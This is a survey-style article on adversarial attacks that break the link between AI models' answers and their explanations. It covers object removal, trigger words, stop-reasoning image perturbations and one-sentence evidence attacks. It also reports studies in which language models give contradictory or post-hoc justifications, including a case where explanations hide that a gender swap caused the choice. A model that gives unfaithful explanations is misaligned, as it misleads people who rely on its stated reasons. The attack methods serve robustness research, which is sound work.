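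The two studies count different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. Islam and colleagues count reasoning as yielding if it moves toward the user's claim, even if it still reaches the correct answer. They count an answer as yielding only if it matches the one the user proposed. The tonsil example would not count under either measure, because the reasoning did not yield and the user had not proposed an answer.

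## Can an edit spoil the explanation while the answer stays the same?

In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues showed a self-explaining model a photo of a man and asked, "Is this an old photo?" The model answered no and gave the man's modern clothing as its reason. After they edited the people out of the photo, the model still answered no, but its explanation changed to "It is in black and white."

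The answer is still right, but the explanation is false because the photo is in vivid color, not black and white. The explanation also supports the opposite answer, since a black-and-white photo is more likely to be old. An accuracy check would miss this failure, and so would the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues, which is inconclusive when the prediction stays the same.

The explanation did need a new reason, because the man was gone. It could have cited the colors, as the human-written explanation for this photo does.

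### Removing an object from the photo

Yeh and colleagues used photos from VQA-X and a similar dataset, A-OKVQA. They removed only objects that the explanation mentions but the question and answer do not:

$$S_{\text{candidate}} = S_E \cap (S_I \setminus S_{QA}),$$

where $S_I$ is the set of objects in the image, $S_{QA}$ the set in the question and answer, and $S_E$ the set in the explanation. If several objects qualify, the attack picks the most frequent one. An image generator then fills the gap with plausible background.

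The photos come from a collection that labels 80 kinds of object, so the researchers first matched everyday words to those kinds, for example "taxi" and "van" to "car". In the old-photo case, the explanation mentions a man but neither the question nor the answer mentions a person, so the attack removed the people from the photo.

The rule is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, but the model's answer sometimes changed. When asked "Is this the ocean?" about a photo of a dog in a lake, the model first answered no and cited the dog. After the dog was removed, it answered yes, because "There are large, green trees and a lake." This explanation also doesn't match the answer, but here the explanation is true and the answer is wrong.

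### Replacing a word in the question

The other attack swaps words in the question for near-synonyms. It uses an existing method, BERT-Attack, in which a language model proposes replacements and ranks the resulting questions by fluency. A second model converts the original and new questions into lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, and the attack rejects any new question with a similarity below 0.8.

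In one case, an edit changed "Is this room clean?" to "Is this room neat?" The model correctly answered yes, but its explanation was "There is a toilet and a sink," which may be true but isn't a reason to call a room neat.

In another case, the photo shows people in costume, and "Is this at an event?" became "Is this at an invitational?" The model answered no and gave the explanation "There are no people in the picture." The explanation is false, but "no" may be the correct answer to the new question, because an invitational is usually a tournament for invited competitors. A similarity of 0.8 evidently doesn't guarantee that two questions mean the same thing.

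### Scores without a contradiction rate

The attacked model, a compressed version of GPT-2 called DistilGPT2, received the photo as a list of image features and wrote an answer and then an explanation as one continuous text. *NLX-GPT* (2022) introduced this design for image questions, arguing that earlier systems separated the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer by using one model to answer and another to explain. The old-photo case shows that an answer and an explanation from the same model can still disagree.

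Yeh and colleagues compared object removal with DR and SSP, two earlier attacks that alter an image's pixels without removing anything. The table gives the average score for the correctness of the model's responses, where higher is better. The "right answers only" rows leave out explanations given with a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Responses included | DR | SSP | Object removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
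| VQA-X | All | 2.79 | 2.72 | 2.20 |
| VQA-X | Right answers only | 3.03 | 2.98 | 2.39 |
| A-OKVQA | All | 2.22 | 2.26 | 1.93 |
| A-OKVQA | Right answers only | 3.09 | 3.00 | 2.72 |

Object removal lowered the explanation scores most, even when the answer was correct. Scores for detail and understanding of context followed the same pattern. Answer accuracy fell less than these scores did. On VQA-X, it was 74.1% under DR, 72.6% under SSP and 70.1% under object removal.

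The researchers compared the synonym attack with a simpler edit that makes one noun plural, as in "Is this rooms clean?" They report that on VQA-X, word overlap with the human explanations, measured by BLEU-2, was 4% lower under the synonym attack. On A-OKVQA, a related measure, METEOR, was 1.9% lower. They also tried a defence that adds background knowledge to the question.

BLEU and METEOR measure similarity to human explanations, and the other scores rate quality, so none of these numbers measures how often a model contradicts its own prediction. A model could lose points for a vague explanation that contradicts nothing, or keep most of them with a false explanation that shares words with the human one.

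Object removal causes a further problem for measures of similarity because the attack deliberately deletes something that the human explanation mentions. If that explanation is "The man is wearing modern clothing" and the man is gone, even a perfect model would have to say something else, and its score would fall. The quality scores have the same problem if the judge used the human explanations as a reference. Yeh and colleagues also give no scores for unedited photos, so the total effect of either attack is unknown. Their examples are better evidence than their averages, but they don't show how common such failures are.

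### Recoloring the photo

Changing a photo's colors leaves its people and objects in place, so a change in the model's explanation is harder to justify. Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro (2023), in *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, used such edits against a version of NLX-GPT that names the activity in a photo and explains its prediction. Their attack is black-box, meaning it uses only the model's outputs.

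The experiment started with 1,829 photos whose activity the model had named correctly. One goal was to change the explanation but keep the predicted activity the same, and the other was to change the predicted activity but keep the explanation similar. If explanations depended closely on predictions, both should be difficult.

One type of edit recolors regions at random, up to 1,000 times per photo. It doesn't recolor people, and it keeps sky, plants and water within believable color ranges. The other applies a series of photo filters, such as contrast, brightness and sharpness, and uses an evolutionary search to find the most effective combination. Some versions edit only selected areas, based partly on a map of the model's attention. Others also try to keep the edited photo close to the original.

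To compare two explanations, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers, then rescaled the cosine similarity between the lists to run from 0 to 1. "He is standing on a bridge with a backpack on his back" and "he is wearing a backpack and standing on a bridge" score 0.97. The first sentence and "he is standing in a field with a frisbee in his hand" score 0.69. The researchers counted explanations as similar at 0.85 or above and as different below that, a cut-off they chose after eleven people rated 90 pairs.

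| Edit | Same activity, different explanation | Different activity, similar explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random recoloring | 73.82% | 64.62% |
| Filters on the whole photo | 77.53% | 63.09% |
| Filters on selected areas | 67.47% | 51.33% |
| Filters on the whole photo, kept close to the original | 49.45% | 47.62% |
| Filters on selected areas, kept close to the original | 51.76% | 43.47% |

The edits thus often changed either the answer or the explanation, but not both. They lowered the photos' quality only slightly by an automatic measure, from an average of about 0.70 to between 0.65 and 0.68. Baia and colleagues did not ask people whether the edited photos looked natural.

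The 77.53% measures how often the explanations differ, and different explanations may not contradict each other. For example, a model might justify "hiking" first by a man's backpack and then by the trail he is on, and both reasons could be true. The cut-off also raises the figure, because explanations with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 count as different even though raters found them "somehow similar".

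The results in the right-hand column are more troubling, since a reason for one activity should not usually fit another. But the model names activities in its own words, and any different name counts as a change. A switch from "hiking" to "backpacking" could therefore count, even though the old explanation would still fit. Baia and colleagues don't report how many of the changes were this small.

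In side experiments, an older recoloring method that aimed only to change the predicted activity did so on about 80% of the photos. The explanation also stayed similar on 37.23% of all photos, which is nearly half of those where the prediction changed. With filters on the whole photo, that share was about a third. These figures are better evidence of a weak link between prediction and explanation than the higher success rates, because the search did not select for similar explanations.

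### Moving a heatmap

A heatmap, a different kind of explanation, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction. Researchers have known for years that small changes to an image can move the highlighted area without changing the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extended this finding to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.

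CLIP labels an image by comparing a summary of the whole image with each possible label. The heatmap comes from comparing small patches of the image with text. Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, alters pixels to make patches match a chosen word, while a second condition keeps the label the same. In one example, the model still labels the picture "bench", but the heatmap moves away from the bench.

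The attack changed label probabilities by at most 0.4 percentage points. It also moved the heatmaps less than the examples suggest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, the area highlighted both before and after the attack, divided by the total area highlighted at either time, was between 0.45 and 0.55. This means that roughly 60% to 70% of the highlighted area stayed the same. On Flickr30k, another photo collection, about 84% to 93% stayed the same.

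This attack can make a heatmap highlight the wrong part of the input, but unlike a written explanation, a heatmap contains no statement that could contradict the model's answer.

### When the model reasons before it answers

The models that Yeh's and Baia's groups attacked give the answer first. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. They aimed to cause wrong answers, but their results also show how closely changes in the reasoning are linked to changes in the answer.

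They had full access to the models and changed the pixels of each image within a fixed limit, so that the changes were hard to see. The prompt asked for at least three sentences of reasoning, followed by the letter of an answer option. They compared three attacks:

- The answer attack makes the correct letter less likely and ignores the reasoning.
- The rationale attack also pushes the reasoning away from what the model wrote for the original image.
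- The stop-reasoning attack pushes the model to skip its reasoning and start with "The answer is", while also making the correct letter less likely.

The researchers used only questions that the models had answered correctly after reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning was 100% before the attacks. Afterwards it was as follows, with the first column showing the answer attack on models that had not been asked to reason:

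| Model | Dataset | Answer attack, no reasoning | Answer attack | Rationale attack | Stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | A-OKVQA | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | ScienceQA | 1.17% | 31.51% | 44.40% | 11.20% |
| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |
| OpenFlamingo | ScienceQA | 3.66% | 34.73% | 28.87% | 20.04% |
| LLaVA | A-OKVQA | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |
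| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 1.13% | 56.96% | 49.27% | 22.39% |

Reasoning gave some protection against the answer attack, though very little for OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA. Without reasoning, the attack cut that model's accuracy from an already low 34.80% to 3.52%, leaving it with about a tenth of its correct answers. With reasoning, it kept 11.14%.

When the answer attack succeeded, the reasoning usually changed too, although the attack did not target it. This happened in 100% of cases for MiniGPT4, 97.89% for LLaVA and 84.25% for OpenFlamingo. In one example, a model mistook a panda for a bison and gave a false description consistent with that answer, calling the image a black-and-white photograph of a bison.

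In the remaining 15.75% of OpenFlamingo's cases, the reasoning stayed the same while the answer became wrong. If that reasoning had supported the right answer, these cases are explanation-answer mismatches. The other 84.25% may also include mismatches, because reasoning can change without supporting the new answer.

Wang and colleagues examined 100 cases per model under the rationale attack. They distinguished changes to key words, which let a reader infer the answer, from trivial changes to other words. Successful attacks usually involved key changes. When only trivial words changed, the model tended to keep its correct answer. An edit can therefore change the reasoning without changing the answer, but mostly when the changed words don't matter to the conclusion. In the researchers' examples, the key word is the answer itself, so this result may partly reflect models repeating a conclusion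 they have already written.

The stop-reasoning attack was the most effective of the three in every case. When it succeeded, it usually left no explanation to compare with the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that newer image models also became less certain of their answers under "Stop-Think" prompting, even when their accuracy improved. That study tested for mismatches more directly by having a language model check whether the final judgment in the reasoning matched the answer.

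Some recent models reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a nearly invisible image change that made one of them give a wrong answer. The model's internal steps, such as zooming in, failed to recover the evidence. Users of such a model have no written reasoning to check for conflicts with the answer.

### Trigger words and extractive rationales

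An extractive rationale only copies words from the input, so it can't invent facts, but it can still become useless as an explanation. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which one part selects words or sentences and a second part predicts the label from that selection alone.

Their attack, UAT2E, inserts the same meaningless words, called triggers, into every input in a dataset. One set of triggers for beer reviews includes "yet coincidentally first as given". The attack looks for triggers $a$ that maximize

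$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_z - \beta D_y\right],$$

where $D_z$ measures how much the selection changes, $D_y$ measures how much the prediction changes, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the prediction. With full access to the model, the search repeatedly replaces individual trigger words with ones that improve this score. One version tries to stop the model from selecting its original words, and another tries to make it select only the triggers.

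Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests on five models and five datasets. For one model, SPECTRA, they compared UAT2E on beer reviews with triggers that people had written for an earlier attack on predictions:

| | UAT2E | Hand-written triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
| Match with human-marked words, before and after | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
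| Share of trigger words selected | 51.13% | 14.91% |

The hand-written triggers damaged the predictions and barely affected the rationales, while UAT2E did the reverse. The rationale scores cover only reviews whose predictions stayed the same.

However, UAT2E left most of the useful evidence in place. After the attack, the model still selected 83.08% of the words that both it and the human annotators had originally selected. Much of the damage came from the model also selecting meaningless words, which helps explain why the predictions survived.

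These spoiled rationales are still faithful in one sense, because the second part of the model received only the selected words. But they have lost plausibility, since a reader can't see why "yet" or a comma would matter to a beer's rating. They also don't explain the selection itself, which trigger words may have influenced even when the model did not select them.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to two known weaknesses. Some models had learned to select meaningless words or punctuation. Others selected words that merely tend to accompany a label, such as comments on a beer's taste when the task concerned its appearance. Across six combinations of model and dataset, one of these problems appeared in 42.6% to 68.4% of the affected samples.

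Training on rationales that people had marked did not protect the models. Under attack, they still selected more triggers and meaningless words, and dropped some human-marked words they had selected before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training may even help the attacker by giving the search more accurate information about which words influence the selection. Using BERT, a stronger pretrained text model, did not prevent the damage either. Models with BERT generally lost more points than those with an older type of network, but they started from higher scores and lost a smaller proportion of them.

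A person who read an edited beer review would see that something was wrong, because the attack inserts up to 25 words into reviews that average about 143. An automated system might not detect the attack, especially if it monitored only the predictions.

Stable predictions are also a poor sign of stable rationales. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on adversarial examples meant to make its predictions more robust, but its rationales remained about as vulnerable to UAT2E as before, and in one setting became more vulnerable. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) presents a newer way to extract rationales but leaves their resistance to attack for future work.

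## Do large language models justify opposite answers to related questions?

Language models can contradict themselves even on ordinary questions that aren't designed to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of two names. For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. One answer must be yes and the other no, but a model sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

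Swapping two names is an ordinary rewording rather than an optimized attack. eIA and eKnowIA start from a model's own explanation and search for an input that will make the model contradict it. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked every model the same questions, written in advance. Their rates measure how often contradictions occur in that fixed set, and an attacker who searched for contradictions could presumably find more.

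### When a pair counts

The questions cover 29 properties, such as the length of a book, the release date of a film or the latitude of a town. The researchers chose obscure subjects to make the questions hard, and used only values they found in at least two sources. A language model filtered out ambiguous questions. The final set had 4,834 pairs.

Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times, which gives 20 responses per pair. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

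- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all pairs with the same property and comparison, such as "longer" for books, the model's answers lean towards yes or no by at least five points from an even split.
- The question that the model gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against this lean.

The accuracy criterion amounts to a count of identical answers. Suppose a model says yes $a$ times out of ten when yes is correct, and $b$ times out of ten when no is correct. The difference in accuracy is then

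$$\frac{a}{10} - \frac{10-b}{10} = \frac{a+b-10}{10},$$

which reaches 0.5 when $a + b = 15$. A model that leans towards yes must therefore say yes in at least 15 of the 20 responses.

The criteria exclude two simpler kinds of error. A model that consistently answers as if Lota were larger than Buffalo gets both questions wrong, so its accuracy doesn't differ between them. A model that guesses would give 15 or more identical answers on about 4% of pairs by chance, but its answers across a group of pairs would rarely differ from an even split by five percentage points or more.

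### The Ajay River and the salt flat

The Ajay River is in India, about 23 degrees north of the equator, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, about 24 degrees south. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one of those correct responses, it reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of a place in the Southern Hemisphere.

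When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model should have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reason given in many of these responses was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. This is a cross-input contradiction, because the explanation for one version of the question relies on a comparison that the explanation for the other rejects. The two versions differ only in the order of the names, which the explanations never mention.

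Some readers may agree with the model that the comparison is odd, so the researchers repeated the test with 2,650 new pairs of places. They compared latitudes only where the longitudes were nearly the same, and vice versa. GPT-4o-mini still failed on 9.06% of these pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on none.

### From 13.49% to two pairs

In the main test, GPT-4o-mini had the highest failure rate, at 13.49% of pairs (about 650). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, failing on two pairs (0.04%) when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Without thinking, it failed on 1.84%, more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.45%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on seven pairs (0.14%), and GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 each failed on 0.37%.

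The 0.04% figure is low partly because the model often declined to answer, and it can't contradict itself when it declines. On 27.1% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose to about 12. The researchers read some of these responses and found that the model had made up reasons to answer yes or no.

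Ambiguous questions also matter more for models with low rates. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous. That is small next to GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%, but it could account for many of the failures of a model whose rate is below 1%. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the longer limit usually answered that Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and also that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida. Sources put Mérida's area at 27 or 59 square kilometers, depending on where they draw the boundary. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but object that the model tended to use whichever figure supported a yes. Before they improved the filter, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

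Chance also explains some of the unfaithful pairs. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for such pairs from the eight models with the lowest rates, on average 76% of the pairs still met the criteria.

### Changed facts, switched arguments and unreversed answers

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model sort the unfaithful pairs by how the explanations differed. A pair can show more than one pattern, so the rows of this table add up to more than 100%:

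| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Same reasoning, unreversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |

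Gemini 1.5 Pro changed a fact when it compared the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. It consistently gave the length of *House of Leaves* as about 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer, it usually gave that novel's length as more than 800 pages and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave the length of *The Great Hunt* as about 600 pages and again answered yes. The Ajay River case is an example of switched arguments.

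In the last pattern, the model reasons the same way both times but fails to reverse its answer. One of the two answers must then conflict with the reasoning before it, so the explanation contradicts the answer rather than the other explanation. The researchers describe this pattern as less common, yet it appears in most of the unfaithful pairs for four of the six models in the table.

These percentages are rough because judges agreed only moderately on the patterns. The published example of unreversed answers is also confusing, and the paper may have printed its two questions in the wrong order. Gemini 1.5 Pro reasons that Qabu Shamsiyah is north of Deir Huwayt, then answers no when asked whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt, which is consistent with its reasoning.

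### Does the model decide before it reasons?

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the form of a question inclines a model towards yes or no, and that the model then builds an argument for that answer. They also suggest that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls. In that case, each argument could accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and the error would come from the facts it recalled.

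One of their cases fits either view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking nearly always answered that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and also that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but dated *Puratchikkaaran* sometimes before that year and sometimes after, for instance to 1990 or 2013. The model could not reliably date *Puratchikkaaran*. When the researchers asked for the date directly, it answered with thinking turned off that it had no specific information, and with thinking turned on it gave years between 1987 and 2013. Doubt appeared in 32% of its thinking but never in its final responses.

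Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had switched arguments but unchanged facts. These pairs are the best evidence against the rival explanation, because differences in recall can't account for them.

Changed facts without switched arguments were more common, with a median of 52%. The researchers think these changes also suggest motivated reasoning, because the model states the right value for one question and a wrong one for the other. But their criteria select pairs that a model mostly gets right in one order and wrong in the other, so we would expect this pattern whatever the cause. The consistent lean towards yes or no isn't conclusive either. The words "longer than" might lead a model to recall a high page count for whichever book comes first, and that alone would produce a yes in both orders.

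Arcuschin and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B says yes to a given type of question. The probe used only the model's internal activations from the prompt. On properties left out of its training, the best version accounted for 67% of the variation in how often the model says yes, so the model's lean toward yes or no is partly predictable before it starts to reason. This doesn't show that the lean causes the answer, since the type of question could also influence which facts the model recalls later. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and suggest altering the activations to see whether the answers change.

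Training models to please users doesn't fully explain the bias. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only general pretraining, failed on 3.25% of question pairs, compared with 2.09% for the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* similarly reports that pretrained models already show some effects of wording on yes-or-no answers.

### Tests on newer models

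The models in the reversed-question test date from 2024 and 2025. Huang (2026) ran a related test in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", but these models often didn't.

A model may lean towards yes because it favors the word "yes", the option printed first, or the verdict itself, so Huang also varied the order and labels of the answer options. The largest apparent leans came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no difference between the two phrasings but had a hidden bias towards one verdict. A low rate of contradictory answers to reversed questions is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Asking the models to reason changed these biases but did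 not remove them. Huang measured only the answers, not how the models would justify them.

Mayne and colleagues give an example in which the models also explain their answers. GPT-5.2 made a choice in a moral dilemma and explained that it doesn't take active measures that cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it broke this rule and chose a harmful active measure. Its explanations never mentioned gender, even though the swap had caused the change. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way.

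This is one case from a study whose overall findings were more favorable. A model's own explanation helped others predict its behavior more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer did. So explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, even though they can fail badly on a particular question.

### Models that propose their own edits

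Another way to test a model's account of itself is to ask which change to the input would reverse its answer, and then make that change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024. On e-SNLI, the test has three steps:

1. The model decides whether a short text entails a statement, answering only yes or no.
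2. The same model edits the text as little as possible so that its answer would change.
3. The model receives the edited text as a new question and answers again.

In an invented example, the text is "A man sleeps on a bench" and the statement is "A man is resting". The model answers yes, then changes the text to "A man jogs past a bench" to turn its answer into no. The edit works if the model answers no when given the new text. If it still answers yes, it was wrong about what would change its answer.

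The researchers compared three versions of the test. In one, the model answered and edited in separate conversations, and in another it did both in the same conversation. In the third, it listed the words behind its answer before editing them. The table shows how often the edits worked:

| Model | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 22.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
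| Llama 3B | 20.7% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 8B | 64.8% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 70B | 87.2% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 52.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 55.4% | 65.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 80.0% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.7% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 93.7% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

Larger models did much better. Across e-SNLI and a set of movie reviews, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, which agrees with the trend Siegel's group found across 75 models.

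A model that answered at random would change its answer half the time, so the 52.8% for the smallest Qwen model may reflect unstable answers more than self-knowledge. The highest rates may not show self-knowledge either, because a model can succeed simply by knowing the task. Anyone who understands English can predict that a model will say a jogging man isn't resting, without any insight into that particular model. The two largest models' edits also changed over a fifth of the text on average.

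Listing the words first usually made the edits smaller and moved them towards the words that human annotators had highlighted, but it did not consistently make the edits work more often. The edits therefore looked more like human reasoning but did not become a better guide to the model's behavior.

Success also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six datasets. On school mathematics problems, most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time. In one problem, a box starts with two pounds of jelly beans and ends up weighing 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when it solved the revised problem.

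The success rate on these problems rose considerably when the earlier conversation remained in the model's context. The model could then see which answer it was supposed to reach, so agreement under those conditions is weak evidence of how it would respond to the revised problem alone.

### One added sentence

Unlike a model proposing its own edits, an attacker may choose a sentence to mislead the model. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* that one such sentence is often enough. Their method, the one-relation attack, targets a single unstated link between the evidence and the conclusion.

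The attacker is a language model, GPT-5.6-luna. It receives the question, the evidence and the correct answer, and lists the links that the conclusion depends on. It picks one link that matters to the answer and looks open to doubt, then writes up to ten sentences that qualify it. The sentences should be true according to the evidence and must not state the wrong answer. The attack adds these sentences to the original evidence one at a time and stops when the target model answers incorrectly.

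In one example, code shows the contents of a log on a web page without guarding against malicious text in the log. GPT-5.6-luna, also one of the targets, correctly judged the code vulnerable. The attack then added a note that a write to a 512-byte block of memory stays within its limits. The note is true but has nothing to do with the web page, yet the model now judged the code safe with a stated confidence of 0.98.

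Hu and colleagues attacked 18 models on 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 pieces of code. The rates below are the average shares of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Task | Models | First sentence | Any of ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Proprietary | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Medical questions | Open-weight | 25.8% | 66.8% |
| Code | Proprietary | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Code | Open-weight | 60.4% | 93.1% |

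When allowed ten attempts per question, the attack overturned 54.9% of correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% from open-weight ones, averaged over the two tasks. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing the target's response, the attack overturned 36.6% of GPT-5.6-luna's correct medical answers and 32.0% of its correct answers about code.

The results on code are less impressive than they look. Half of the pieces of code were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the open-weight models averaged only 54.4% before the attack. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that were easy to overturn. A comparison on 100 pieces of code supports this. With three attempts each, the attack changed 37% of GPT-5.6-luna's answers, while sentences that only restated part of the code changed 28%. The difference was much larger on 100 medical questions,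 where the attack changed 55% of answers and restatements changed 11%.

Each model had to give a one-sentence reason and list the sentences or notes it had relied on, but Hu and colleagues analyze only the answers and the stated confidence. Their results therefore don't show how often the reasons left out the added sentence. If a model called the code safe and cited the note about memory as its reason, its decision would be bad, but its explanation might still be faithful.

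## What do the success rates show?

The main success rates in this literature range from 0.04% to 59.04%. These rates can't reliably rank models by consistency, because the studies counted different failures, divided by different totals and searched with very different amounts of effort.

For comparison, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for edits that keep a model's answer correct but spoil the reasoning it writes afterwards. Their attack, MATCHA, inserts random tokens into a question, about one for every five original tokens. It then replaces the ones that look most likely to disturb the reasoning but not the answer. In one problem, three people have 9, 5 and 2 blue balloons. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 16 both before and after the edit, but its reasoning after the edit reached 18 because the model treated the inserted "amps-bal" as a fourth owner with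 two balloons.

| Study | Model | Rate | Cases counted | Out of | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | The 2018 two-stage model | 4.51% | Distinct pairs of contradictory explanations | 9,824 test instances | Cross-input contradiction |
| Jang and colleagues | WT5-base | 12.88% | Instances with at least one contradiction | 9,824 test instances | Cross-input contradiction |
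| Atanasova and colleagues | Two T5-base networks | 59.04% | Questions on which an unmentioned insertion changed the answer | All CoS-E test questions | Omitted cause |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with thinking | 50.7% | First wrong answers that followed correct reasoning | 67 first wrong answers | Explanation-answer mismatch |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% | Reversed question pairs with mostly identical answers | 4,834 pairs | Cross-input contradiction, sometimes mismatch |
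| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 14.7% | Right answers with wrong reasoning after an edit | About 212 mathematics problems first answered correctly | Includes mismatches |

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* has no row because it reports the quality of explanations, not how many contradict something.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Two of these studies tested nearly the same model. WT5-base and one of the joint models of Atanasova and colleagues are both versions of T5-base that learned to give an answer and an explanation for it. Their results were as follows:

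| Dataset | Contradictions found by eKnowIA | Omitted causes found by the counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 12.88% | 31.05% |
| CoS-E | 0.95% | 48.62% |

eKnowIA's success rate is about 14 times lower on CoS-E than on e-SNLI, but the model does worse on CoS-E in the counterfactual test. The two tests measure different failures. Also, on CoS-E, eKnowIA could change only the wrong answer options, while the counterfactual test could insert words into the question.

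Even the two rates for the same failure on the same 9,824 instances aren't comparable. If 100 instances all led to the same contradictory pair, the 2020 method would count 1 and the 2023 method would count 100.

A comparison can also reverse depending on which problems the total includes. Among problems that Llama-3-8B had first answered correctly, MATCHA succeeded on 14.7% of the multi-step GSM8K problems and 10.2% of the one-step SingleEq problems. Jiang and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is more fragile. But the model had to answer before it reasoned, and it got only 16.1% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 80.5% in SingleEq. As a share of all problems, the attack succeeded on about 2.4% of GSM8K and 8.2% of SingleEq. Similarly, the 50.7% for Qwen3-32B falls to roughly 6% when the total includes questions on which the model never gave in.

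The studies also differ in how many failures they require to count a case. Atanasova and colleagues counted a question if any one of its insertions exposed an omission. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if at least 15 of 20 responses gave the same answer, so they did not count occasional lapses. The 0.04% rate therefore covers only persistent contradictions. It is based on two pairs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.15%.

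### What a search can establish

A search-based success rate is a lower bound on the share of instances that are vulnerable to at least one possible attack, provided that the contradictions it counts are real. A genuine contradiction proves that an instance is vulnerable, but when an attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The bound can be far below the true share. On WT5-base, the success rate was 2.19% with eIA and 12.88% with eKnowIA.

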